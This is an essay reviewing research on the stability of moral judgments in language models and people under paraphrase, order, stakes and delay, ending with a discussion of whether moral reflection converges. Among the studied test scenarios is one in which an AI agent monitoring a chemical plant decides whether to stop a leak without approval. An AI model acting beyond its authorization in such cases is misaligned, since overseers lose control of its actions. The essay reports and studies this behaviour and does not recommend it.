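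Changing the wording affected the models' moral verdicts much more than changing the name of the agent or its manager. The wording changes also altered more of the text, so the two kinds of change weren't matched in strength.

The remaining models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never made the illegal trade under any rewording. They may robustly refuse to break the law, or, as Libert and colleagues point out, they may have learned to recognize the scenario, which was already public. Every rewording kept the scenario's basic structure, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

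They therefore wrote three new scenarios and tested nine models on five full paraphrases of each. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant must decide whether to stop a leak without approval. In another, an agent answers a customer's question about data privacy, either directly or with a link to the policy. They ran each paraphrase at five levels of stakes, 100 times per level. For every model, paraphrasing changed the rate of acting by 46 points or more in at least one scenario at one level of stakes. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points.

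Good performance on one scenario didn't carry over to another. Libert and colleagues computed a single score from stability under paraphrase and three other measures, such as whether a model avoids decisions that are close to a coin flip. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.6. Nine models are too few to show that doing well on one scenario predicts doing badly on the other, but the results show no sign of a general ability that helps with both.

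### Changes that should matter

The same models that were easily moved by irrelevant changes often responded sensibly to changes in the stakes. In most cases, raising the stakes moved a model's choices steadily in one direction or left them unchanged. In a third scenario, an agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. As the price rose from a trivial fee to half of her monthly pension, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of recommending the plan fell from 96% to 2%.

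A model's stable verdicts can also be a sign of rigidity. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer a direct answer, and it kept doing so even after the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. A test that only reworded the question would have scored this consistency as a strength.

Whether a change should affect the verdict is sometimes itself a moral question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

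For each version, the researchers averaged over three ways of asking, two answer orders and ten repetitions, so quirks of the prompt format probably don't explain the results. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of this shift didn't depend on how strictly a model had followed the rules in the original version.

Someone who thinks we owe more to our families would consider some of these shifts correct, while someone who thinks morality requires impartiality would consider them mistakes. Sauter and Schirmer also note that they didn't test irrelevant additions, so we don't know how much of the shift adding any sentence at all would have caused.

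A group of 132 people also judged 20 of the dilemmas. Family ties shifted their verdicts most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3). Consequences had the largest effect on most of the models. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react to the changes as people did. Agreement on a fixed set of cases is therefore poor evidence that a model weighs the same considerations as people.

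Models can also react too little. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small edits that greatly changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of behavior. The table gives some of the average ratings before and after the edits, with negative numbers for behavior rated as wrong.

| Original | Edited version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
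|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator on an elderly neighbor | ... on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves | ... before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copied a classmate's answers on an exam | Copied a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

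The model's verdicts barely changed after the first three edits, but they changed more than people's did after the fourth. Its response to the first three resembles that of the digit classifier, which kept its answer after a 6 had become something else. A tester who assumed that a one-letter edit is trivial would have recorded nearly perfect stability.

The first edit also shows why robustness to typing errors can cause mistakes. Cutting off a beard "to shave him" is odd wording, so a model that has learned to ignore typing errors might take "shave" for a misspelling of "shame". The better a model gets at ignoring wrong letters, the more likely it is to miss a one-letter change that matters. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and larger recent models may handle these examples better, but they face the same trade-off.

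### Does longer reasoning help?

The evidence so far suggests that working through a dilemma before answering does very little to help a model settle on reasons that hold up when the wording changes.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared models with and without extended reasoning on 1,200 original and rewritten posts. They measured how often a model gave the same verdict under three protocols: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

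OpenAI's o3-mini was more self-consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% compared with 58.9%). The models also differ in ways other than reasoning, so reasoning may not be the cause.

One possible explanation is that longer reasoning mostly defends the model's first impression. In 58% of cases, the model leaned toward a verdict in the first third of its written analysis, before it had properly considered both sides. Models also gave less consistent verdicts on dilemmas where they stopped to check their reasoning, probably because hard dilemmas cause both the checking and the inconsistency.

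Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on. Tennant and colleagues ran all four models with their default reasoning and still found the order effects, but without a comparison we can't tell whether reasoning made them smaller.

A model can also reason its way to the right facts without changing its choice. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) studies simple emergencies in which a living creature is in little danger and an object is about to be seriously damaged. For example, a healthy dog is standing in five centimeters of clean water when an e-reader falls in beside it. The model can move the dog first or rescue the e-reader first.

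At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol dealt with the person or animal first in 31% of its answers. Human raters never did, but the researchers had chosen the scenes partly for that reason. When the researchers put the person or animal in real danger, or replaced them with a sturdy object, the model always dealt first with whatever was at greater risk, so it could compare the risks in those cases.

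Li and colleagues also asked models to state the risk to each side before choosing. On eight scenes selected because models often favored the living creature, Qwen3.5 27B with extended reasoning ranked the risks correctly every time but still dealt with the creature first in 58% of conversations.

To find out why, the team edited the models' reasoning. Inserting a general rule that people or animals come before property raised the share of choices favoring the person or animal by 19 to 38 points across four models. Reminders of the physical facts shifted choices toward the object by 5 points at most. In three Qwen models, neutralizing such a rule when the models had produced it on their own lowered the share by 10 to 15 points, while paraphrasing it had no such effect. Robustness to rewording the rule therefore did not carry over to removing it, even though both edits changed the same passage.

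Li and colleagues describe these as local effects, meaning the effects of a particular edit at a particular point in the reasoning. Their benchmark has 285 prompts, but 140 of these only substitute one animal for another, so they treat the set as 34 independent situations in their statistics. By the same reasoning, many rewordings of one dilemma count as a single situation.

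## Human moral judgment under changes of order, wording and delay

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave the same hypothetical moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. The order affected the verdicts of all three groups by a similar amount.

Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Most people consider pushing worse. But people who had just read a case like Push rated flipping the switch about half a point worse on a seven-point scale, so they were more likely to give the two actions the same rating.

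The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Of the philosophers who read the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed this doctrine, compared with 46% of those who first read the cases of killing as a means.

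Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the order effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the person.

All participants also judged two disaster scenarios modeled on an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. In one, a disease threatens 800 people. The safe program saves 200 of them, and the risky one has a 1/4 chance of saving everyone and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", though the numbers were equivalent.

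| Judgment | One condition | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of flipping the switch (1–7) | 3.2 if judged first | 4.2 if judged second |
| Badness of dropping the person | 4.8 if judged first | 4.3 if judged second |
| Badness of pushing the person | 5.5 if judged first | 5.2 if judged second |
| Same rating for Push and Switch | 24% if Switch came first | 45% if Push came first |
| Philosophers choosing the risky program | 32% with "saved" | 79% with "die" |
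| Others choosing the risky program | 43% with "saved" | 83% with "die" |

The wording effect looks slightly larger for philosophers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the wording effect might be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the two descriptions give different information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should have had the same effect in the second disaster people read about, where choices were closer to an even split. This is a fair point but not decisive, because someone who has just chosen the risky program may choose it again to be consistent.

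### Reflection and expertise

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The median time on the first trolley case rose from 49 to 98 seconds.

Reflection changed people's verdicts but didn't make them less dependent on order or wording. People who reflected gave the two trolley cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for other participants, so they evidently thought about the cases differently. But the study found no sign that reflection reduced the difference in ratings between the two orders, and it was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small effect.

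Order effects were also no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who said they had a stable opinion about them, or the 20% who claimed expertise. Ethics specialists gave the two cases the same rating 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% for the remaining philosophers. With only 99 specialists and many such comparisons, this probably doesn't mean that specializing in ethics makes people more susceptible to order effects, but it doesn't support the idea that specializing protects them.

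The 2012 finding that order affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not hold up. Philosophers now endorsed it at nearly the same rate in both orders (59% and 62%). They also judged whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better or worse than harming them less personally. The order of the cases had no detectable effect on their answers, but the choice of cases did, although both are irrelevant to the question. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that personal harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

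Later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' moral judgments and have found further effects, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

Reflection may fail to remove order effects because reasoning helps to produce them. Suppose one person first decides that pushing is wrong, then notices that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and concludes that flipping it is wrong too. Another person first approves of flipping the switch, then finds pushing so repellent that she looks for a difference between the cases. Both have reasoned sensibly, but they end up with different views about the switch.

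The philosophers Kumar and Campbell favor an explanation of this kind, which they call consistency reasoning. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, object that none of the studies Kumar and Campbell cite was designed to test it, and that other explanations are plausible. For example, the first case may draw attention to one causal chain, which people then look for in the second. If so, the order effect looks much more like a mistake.

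### The size of wording effects

Researchers have known for decades that these effects are uneven. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that wording and order could change people's answers, but the effects were "not always large nor did they always appear". Order mattered in a series of problems built around a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

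Even the word used to ask for a verdict can matter. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people about 15 short stories using one of four words. People were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This difference may be warranted, since someone who breaks a promise for a good reason might do something wrong without deserving blame. *It's not right but it's permitted* describes mixed results on whether people treat such terms as interchangeable.

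Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, examined whether moral judgments depend on who acts. In an earlier study, 65% of ordinary participants said that "you" may kill one person to save five in the Switch case, and 90% said that "John" may. Among philosophers, 89% said that "you" may and 64% said that "John" may. The difference was 25 percentage points in both groups, so measuring only its size would not show that the groups respond in opposite directions.

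*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants to estimate the average effect of positive and negative wording. In studies that gave each version to different people, the average effect was a Cohen's $d$ of 0.50. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, so at 0.50 a typical person in the higher-scoring group would score above about 69% of the other group.

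That average is probably too high, because small studies with weak results often go unpublished. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical results, enough to make the overall pattern of results symmetrical. This lowered $d$ to 0.22, which means the typical person in one group would score higher than about 59% of the other group. The correction assumes that missing studies caused the asymmetry, so the true average could be somewhat higher or lower.

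The average is also a poor guide to any particular dilemma, because results varied a lot between studies. By a standard conversion, the difference between 32% and 79% among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.1, more than twice the uncorrected average. Changing the order of the trolley cases gave a $d$ of 0.62 for Switch but only 0.18 for Push.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

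The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects (which philosophers often take to include order effects) make moral intuitions unreliable, so we shouldn't trust them unless we can also support them by argument. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that reliability depends on how likely a person would be to give an incompatible verdict if only the frame changed, so the existence of framing effects isn't enough to show that intuitions are unreliable.

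She estimates this from the difference between groups. If 90% of people approve of an act under one frame and 20% under the other, she infers that 70% would have switched. Across the studies she collected, the average difference was about 20 percentage points, so about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same. She considers this reliable enough for some initial trust. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a belief too unreliable to be justified has a 45% chance of being wrong.

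But a difference between groups gives only the smallest share of people who could have switched, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. If shares $a$ and $b$ of the two groups give a certain verdict, the share $c$ who would switch can lie anywhere in the range

$$|a-b| \;\le\; c \;\le\; \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b).$$

The share of people who rated Push and Switch equally was 24% in one condition and 45% in the other, so anywhere from 21% to 69% of people might have changed their answer. The lower figure is right only if nobody changed against the overall trend. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the highest stability consistent with her data, rather than a neutral estimate. McDonald and colleagues make a related criticism, that a difference between groups isn't the chance that a randomly chosen person's verdict depends on the frame.

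Her estimate also depends on which studies she includes. She leaves out Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem because it asks which program people prefer, which may differ from a moral judgment. Wording shifted choices by 40 to 47 percentage points on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's versions of it, so by her method only 53% to 60% of those choices would have stayed the same under the other wording. However, researchers have mostly studied puzzling cases, and she expects smaller effects on judgments that people hold strongly, such as that torturing a child is wrong.

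### Asking again a week later

People often change their moral verdicts even when the question stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated the dilemmas in the same order six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names so that people would be less likely to remember the stories.

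People rated each act from 1 (definitely do it) to 7 (definitely don't). On average, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the verdict. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. The table gives four of the dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Any change | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Divert poison gas from five workers to one | 56% | 20% |
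| Attract a shark away from five swimmers toward one | 55% | 16% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railroad car | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient and use the organs to save five others | 30% | 8% |

Changing a verdict isn't a fault if the person has found a good reason to, but most of these changes don't seem to have happened for that reason. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, the odds of a reversal were about five times higher where the same person had reversed before. Verdicts changed for good reasons should have lasted better. This evidence is imperfect, because someone who answers carelessly once and then returns to her real view also reverses twice. But less than a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma.

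Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas involving killing were about as stable as judgments about general moral statements from two questionnaires. Surveys of moral preferences rarely detect changes in judgment over time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that the surveys researchers use to set goals for AI systems almost always ask people only once.

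The 14% reversal rate is our closest equivalent to a noise floor for humans. It isn't directly comparable to the reversal rate from running a language model twice, because people's moods and circumstances change during a week, which may raise the rate, and they may remember their earlier answers, which would lower it.

Subtracting this 14% from Demaree-Cotton's 20% would also be a mistake, because the 14% includes everyone who reversed, in either direction, while the 20% is a difference between groups, in which random changes mostly cancel out. To compare them fairly, a researcher could ask everyone the same question, then a week later give half of them the same version again and the other half a reworded one. The extra reversals in the reworded group would show how much the rewording added.

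### Do the same people and judgments resist different changes?

Outside the laboratory, many irrelevant influences may act on a moral judgment at once, so it matters whether they affect the same verdicts. Suppose each of three influences would change 20% of verdicts. If the influences are independent, 49% of verdicts would change under at least one of them ($1 - 0.8^3$), but if they all affect the same verdicts, the total stays at 20%.

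Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how several frames interact, or on whether a small group of people accounts for most of the effects. In 2021, McDonald and colleagues still listed as an open question whether someone susceptible to one type of framing is also susceptible to others. Most studies can't settle this because each person sees only one version. Only 19 of McDonald and colleagues' 109 articles had people judge both versions.

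*Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) comes closest to testing whether the same people show all of these effects, though its stated aim was to measure their extent. It tested four types of framing effect by giving people more than one version, and concludes that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Testing two kinds of change in one experiment isn't enough to show whether they affect the same people. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* varied both the order of facts about a harmful act and the order of questions about wrongness and punishment. Both changes could shift a group's average while affecting different members of the group. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, each person saw one version of each dilemma, and the researchers pooled everyone's answers into a single imaginary respondent.

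Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data might allow a rough test of whether the same people are susceptible to changes in both wording and order. Each person judged one disaster with "saved" and another with "die", so we could pick out the people whose choices followed the wording and check whether the order of the trolley cases also affected them more than it affected the rest. The published comparisons instead divide philosophers by expertise and familiarity. They show that the groups that might have resisted these changes resisted neither kind, but not whether both kinds affected the same individuals.

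In the study of delay, 46% of people reversed none of their six verdicts over the first week, and about 5% reversed three or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, we would expect about 40% and 4%. So people seem to differ a little in how steady they are, but a small group of unusually changeable people can't explain most of the reversals. This evidence covers only delay, not changes of order or wording.

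Slightly better evidence suggests that some judgments resist more than one kind of change. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, proposes that order affects only judgments of acts that people normally accept, and only right after a case they find unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results roughly fit this, since ratings of Switch moved by one point and ratings of Push by only 0.3. Verdicts on pushing someone off a footbridge were also steadier over a week than verdicts on diverting gas, a case similar to Switch.

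This could simply be because verdicts near the middle of the scale are easier to reverse. The share of ratings that changed at all was similar for the footbridge (48%) and the gas (56%). The comparison also rests on a few cases, judged by different people in different studies, and doesn't include rewording. Some judgments may be steady under rewording too. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case matter morally. But we would need to test those intuitions under changes of order and delay before calling them generally robust.

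All of this evidence comes from short, mostly far-fetched stories. Rehren and Blunden cite a review in which almost 80% of studies of how reasoning affects moral judgment used dilemmas about sacrificing someone, and they doubt that the results extend to questions like equality. The people whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to reflect typically spent a minute or two on each case, in a single sitting and without anyone to argue with. Participants in the study of delay had two weeks, and 47% said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas in that time. Only 16% said this had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas.

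## From tested perturbations to the claim that moral reflection converges

The people in these experiments reflected for two weeks at most, but several proposals in ethics and AI safety depend on where much longer reflection would lead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligent AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were the people they hope to be. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is to get box B.

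Anyone who opens the boxes will agree about where the diamond is. Moral questions may not work this way, and Yudkowsky doesn't assume they do. He uses "spread" for cases where someone's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, for example because it depends on chance. The AI should act only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and if humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky therefore treats convergence as a condition for acting rather than a prediction, but his proposal would achieve little if reflection rarely converged.

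Yudkowsky also considers changes to the procedure itself. Programmers have to define how to extrapolate a volition, and different reasonable definitions might lead to essentially the same endpoint or to several. He leaves this open and would accept several endpoints as long as each is a good place to live. He writes that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could make a difference, because "small things have large effects".

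Reflective equilibrium, a more familiar method in philosophy, raises the same problem. A person using it adjusts her principles to fit her judgments about cases, and her judgments to fit her principles, until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as standard practice in moral and political philosophy. Critics object that if two careful people can reach equilibrium with opposite views, being in equilibrium does little to justify either view. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) traces this objection to the 1970s.

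Many philosophers also hold that what a person should value depends on what she would value after ideal reflection. If small accidents decide where her reflection ends, this view gives no single answer. Suppose a woman will read both a soldier's memoir and a pacifist's. If she reads the soldier's first, the pacifist may seem naive, and if she reads the pacifist's first, the soldier may seem like a cautionary example. She ends up with the same information either way, so we can't decide which result to trust by requiring full information. Asking her afterwards whether her reflection went well doesn't help much either, because she will see the path to whichever view she reached as progress.

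*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) asks how wrong our values can be at the start before reflection can no longer correct them. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in the same place. Dai was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that an AI needn't share our values exactly if it is corrigible, meaning roughly that it helps people correct its mistakes. Dai objected that the people correcting it may have mistaken values too. They might, for instance, give too much weight to a current ideology or refuse to hear arguments against it. Correction by such people leads to the right values only if the basin is broad enough to include their values.

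In one reply, a commenter reports that Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that different ways of deliberating converge, but the commenter hadn't asked him why. In another, the researcher Abram Demski guesses that the basin is broad if we are careful, but very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. If so, a tester who tries only the thick dimensions will find agreement every time, as in the two-direction map.

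### The premise that experiments leave open

Someone who wants to show by experiment that reflection converges might argue like this:

1. Testers restarted a process of reflection after changing its starting conditions slightly, in a few specified ways.
2. The conclusions agreed.
3. The kinds of change they tried are representative of all slight changes.
4. So reflection that starts from slightly different conditions ends in the same or similar conclusions.

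An experiment can show that the conclusions agreed across the changes the testers made. Extending that result to other kinds of change requires the premise that the tested changes represent the rest, which the experiment can't establish. In some domains mathematics could justify this premise, because the untested changes are sequences of tested ones, but no sequence of rewordings is equivalent to a different upbringing.

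The word "slight" is also hard to define. We can't rely on appearances, because a change that looks small to us may have a large effect on a particular reasoner. For example, retelling a dilemma from another point of view, with some new wording, looks slight, but it flipped far more of the language models' verdicts than trivial edits did.

One could also call a change slight if it doesn't affect where reflection ends. The claim that reflection converges after slight changes is then true by definition. It would be true even of someone who always adopts the last opinion she heard, because any change that altered her conclusion wouldn't count as slight.

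It seems better to call a change slight if its immediate effect is small, for example if it flips few first verdicts. The claim is then testable, since a small initial effect could either shrink or grow. But it's also easy to see how the claim could be false. Suppose a teacher convinces a student that her intuitions about what she owes to strangers are unreliable, and she starts relying on the teacher's principle instead. If someone asks her that afternoon whether she should return a lost wallet, she'll probably give the same answer as before. After ten years of relying on the principle, she may have very different views about war and foreign aid.

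Defining "slight" this way also doesn't make the tested changes representative of slight changes in general. A rewording and a teacher's lesson can flip equally few first verdicts but affect later reasoning very differently.

### How much a few families can establish

Suppose that a tester could draw families of slight changes at random, like marbles from an urn. If a share $u$ of the families would make reflection end somewhere different, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn families all show stability is $(1-u)^n$. The highest value of $u$ compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

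$$u_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Families tested, all stable | Share of families that could still be unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. If every value of $u$ seemed equally likely before the test, the expected share of unstable families is $1/(n+2)$, which is 20% after three stable families and about 8% after ten. So three stable families are some evidence that most others are stable too, but not enough to rule out that most are unstable.

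Running more tests within a family doesn't change these figures, because a thousand rewordings are still only one draw from the urn. Similar families also add less than one draw each. If ten families fall into two groups, and families in the same group always behave alike, the tester has made only two draws, and the limit rises from 26% to 78%.

Real testers can't draw families at random, because there is no list of families and no agreed way to make one. Rewording could count as one family or as ten, with separate entries for synonyms, sentence order, length, politeness and so on. A tester who could choose how to count could split three stable families into ten, lowering the limit from 63% to 26% without learning anything new.

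A complete list of perturbation families would also need to weight each family by how much moral disagreement it accounts for. Suppose only one family in a hundred causes divergence, but it consists of differences in upbringing. That family could account for most of the moral disagreement in the world, in which case reflection would leave most disagreements in place even though 99% of families were stable.

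Testers mostly choose changes that are easy to make. These alter the question but not the reasoner, so they probably make reflection look more stable than it is. But if a tester deliberately looks for the families of changes most likely to cause divergence, and reflection survives all of them, this is better evidence of stability than the same number of random draws. How much better depends on how good the tester is at finding weaknesses, which she could demonstrate by finding some in other reasoners.

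### Restarting reflection in a simulation

A computer simulation avoids the problem that people can't forget their first attempt at a question. Freivogel used a formal model of reflective equilibrium developed by Beisbart and colleagues. An agent in this model has a set of commitments $C$, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory $T$ that is meant to systematize them. It adjusts the theory and the commitments in turn, trying to increase the score

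$$Z = 0.55\,A + 0.35\,S + 0.10\,F.$$

Here $A$ measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, $S$ how systematic the theory is, and $F$ how close the current commitments are to the initial ones.

In one example, the agent starts with three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages; a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five; and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five workmen. The agent then adopts the theory that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This theory fits the verdicts about the judge and the bridge but not the one about diverting the trolley, so the agent reverses that verdict. Another reasonable agent could keep all three verdicts and look for a better theory.

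To compare different starting points, Freivogel's main test generated 13,000 sets of sentences linked by random arguments and ran the process from two random sets of commitments in each. The model didn't always produce a unique result, but reflection brought the agents' views closer together, which is evidence of partial convergence in the relevant sense. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several justified views, but not just any view.

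Even a single starting point can lead to different results, because the program chooses at random between adjustments that score equally well, and that choice can affect everything that follows. A simulation therefore has a noise floor too, and two agents who end up with different views may differ only by chance.

All the agents in these comparisons used the same three weights, which Freivogel chose because they often led to a complete equilibrium. Since loyalty to initial commitments makes up only a tenth of the score, an agent has little reason to keep a view that conflicts with its theory. People who care more about their first convictions would presumably stay closer to them, so agents that converge from different initial commitments might not converge if their weights also differed.

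Differences in how people handle conflicts between principles and intuitions may matter just as much. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated agents who consider one case at a time. When a principle clashes with an intuition, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or allow the principle to fit less exactly. Two agents with the same principles and intuitions can choose differently and reach different equilibria.

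Left to themselves, the agents tended to diverge. Limiting this took a lot of support, such as shared intuitions, the same starting principles and similar ways of handling conflicts, and even then agents could still diverge. This looks much worse than Freivogel's result partly because the questions differ. Baumgaertner and Lassiter asked whether a whole community would settle on a small number of equilibria, which is much more demanding than two agents moving closer together. Their agents also meet new cases as they go, while Freivogel's have access to all the sentences from the start.

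Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly because their members influence each other. If they're right, agreement among philosophers who read the same journals is weak evidence that each would have reached the same view alone. This matters less for Yudkowsky's claim, because he wants to extrapolate people as they would be after growing up further together, so he counts their influence on each other as part of the process. But agreement within one community still doesn't show that a second community, with different founders, would agree with the first.

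Both models are much simpler than people. The sentences in Freivogel's main simulations are symbols with no content, so no agent can discover that a premise is false or think of an argument that wasn't there at the start. Such discoveries and new arguments may be what makes real people's views converge or diverge.

### When an answer stops changing

Language models offer another way to restart reflection, and they can at least discuss real moral content. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on human feedback could avoid some harmful outputs when told to. This ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a user repeats such instructions over several rounds.

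The experiments mostly used Zephyr-7B, a small model. In one task, the model wrote text that could be offensive, was told to improve it, and revised it over ten rounds. In another, it answered multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes about social groups. The text's toxicity fell and then leveled off, on average within six rounds. The multiple-choice answers usually settled after the first round.

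Liu and colleagues call this convergence, but they mean that performance stops changing from one round to the next. The claim about moral reflection is that different starting points lead to similar conclusions. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the answers after $t$ rounds in two runs that started differently, and let $d$ measure how much two answers differ. An answer settles when

$$d(x_{t+1},\, x_t) \to 0,$$

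while the two runs converge on each other when

$$d(x_t,\, y_t) \to 0.$$

A reasoner's rating can settle even when a small change in the starting point would change the result greatly, and runs from nearby starting points can stay close together without settling. Suppose a reasoner rates an act from 0 (wrong) to 1 (fine), and in every round moves the rating halfway toward whichever end is closer. A run that starts at 0.49 approaches 0, and one that starts at 0.51 approaches 1. By the tenth round, each rating changes by less than 0.001, so both look settled, but the gap between them has grown from 0.02 to more than 0.99.

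Low toxicity scores can also hide disagreement, since polite essays for and against the death penalty may both score as harmless. To test for convergence, someone could give a model opposing first answers to the same moral question, repeat the same neutral instruction, and check whether the final answers reach the same conclusion.

The instructions in the experiment weren't neutral. One asks for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes, which is the standard the model is supposed to meet. When Liu and colleagues used immoral instructions instead, the model's internal activity settled into a more toxic pattern than it showed with no instruction. The endpoint therefore depended on the instructions, which is useful for controlling a model. But a person reflecting on ethics can't rely on such an instruction, because working out which standard to apply is part of her task.

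In another run, immoral instructions replaced the moral ones in rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each time, the model's internal activity immediately moved in the toxic direction, even after several rounds of moral instructions. Moral instructions moved it back. This is a little closer to evidence of convergence, because the model recovered after a perturbation. But it recovered toward the standard in the current instruction, and a different standard would have moved it somewhere else.

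Liu and colleagues also tried to explain why the answers settle. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the model's internal activity, and measured the model's uncertainty by how much its possible answers varied in meaning. Changes in the toxicity measure predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty would rise or fall. They argue that repeated instructions activate moral concepts, which makes the model less uncertain and its answers more stable.

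A model can become less uncertain without finding better reasons. Each round's prompt includes the model's earlier answers, so the model might settle on an answer only because it has more and more of its own text to imitate. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) gives some reason to worry about this, since it reports that models lacked moral sensitivity and could not use outside feedback effectively. A model that barely responds to feedback will settle quickly, whatever its first answer was.

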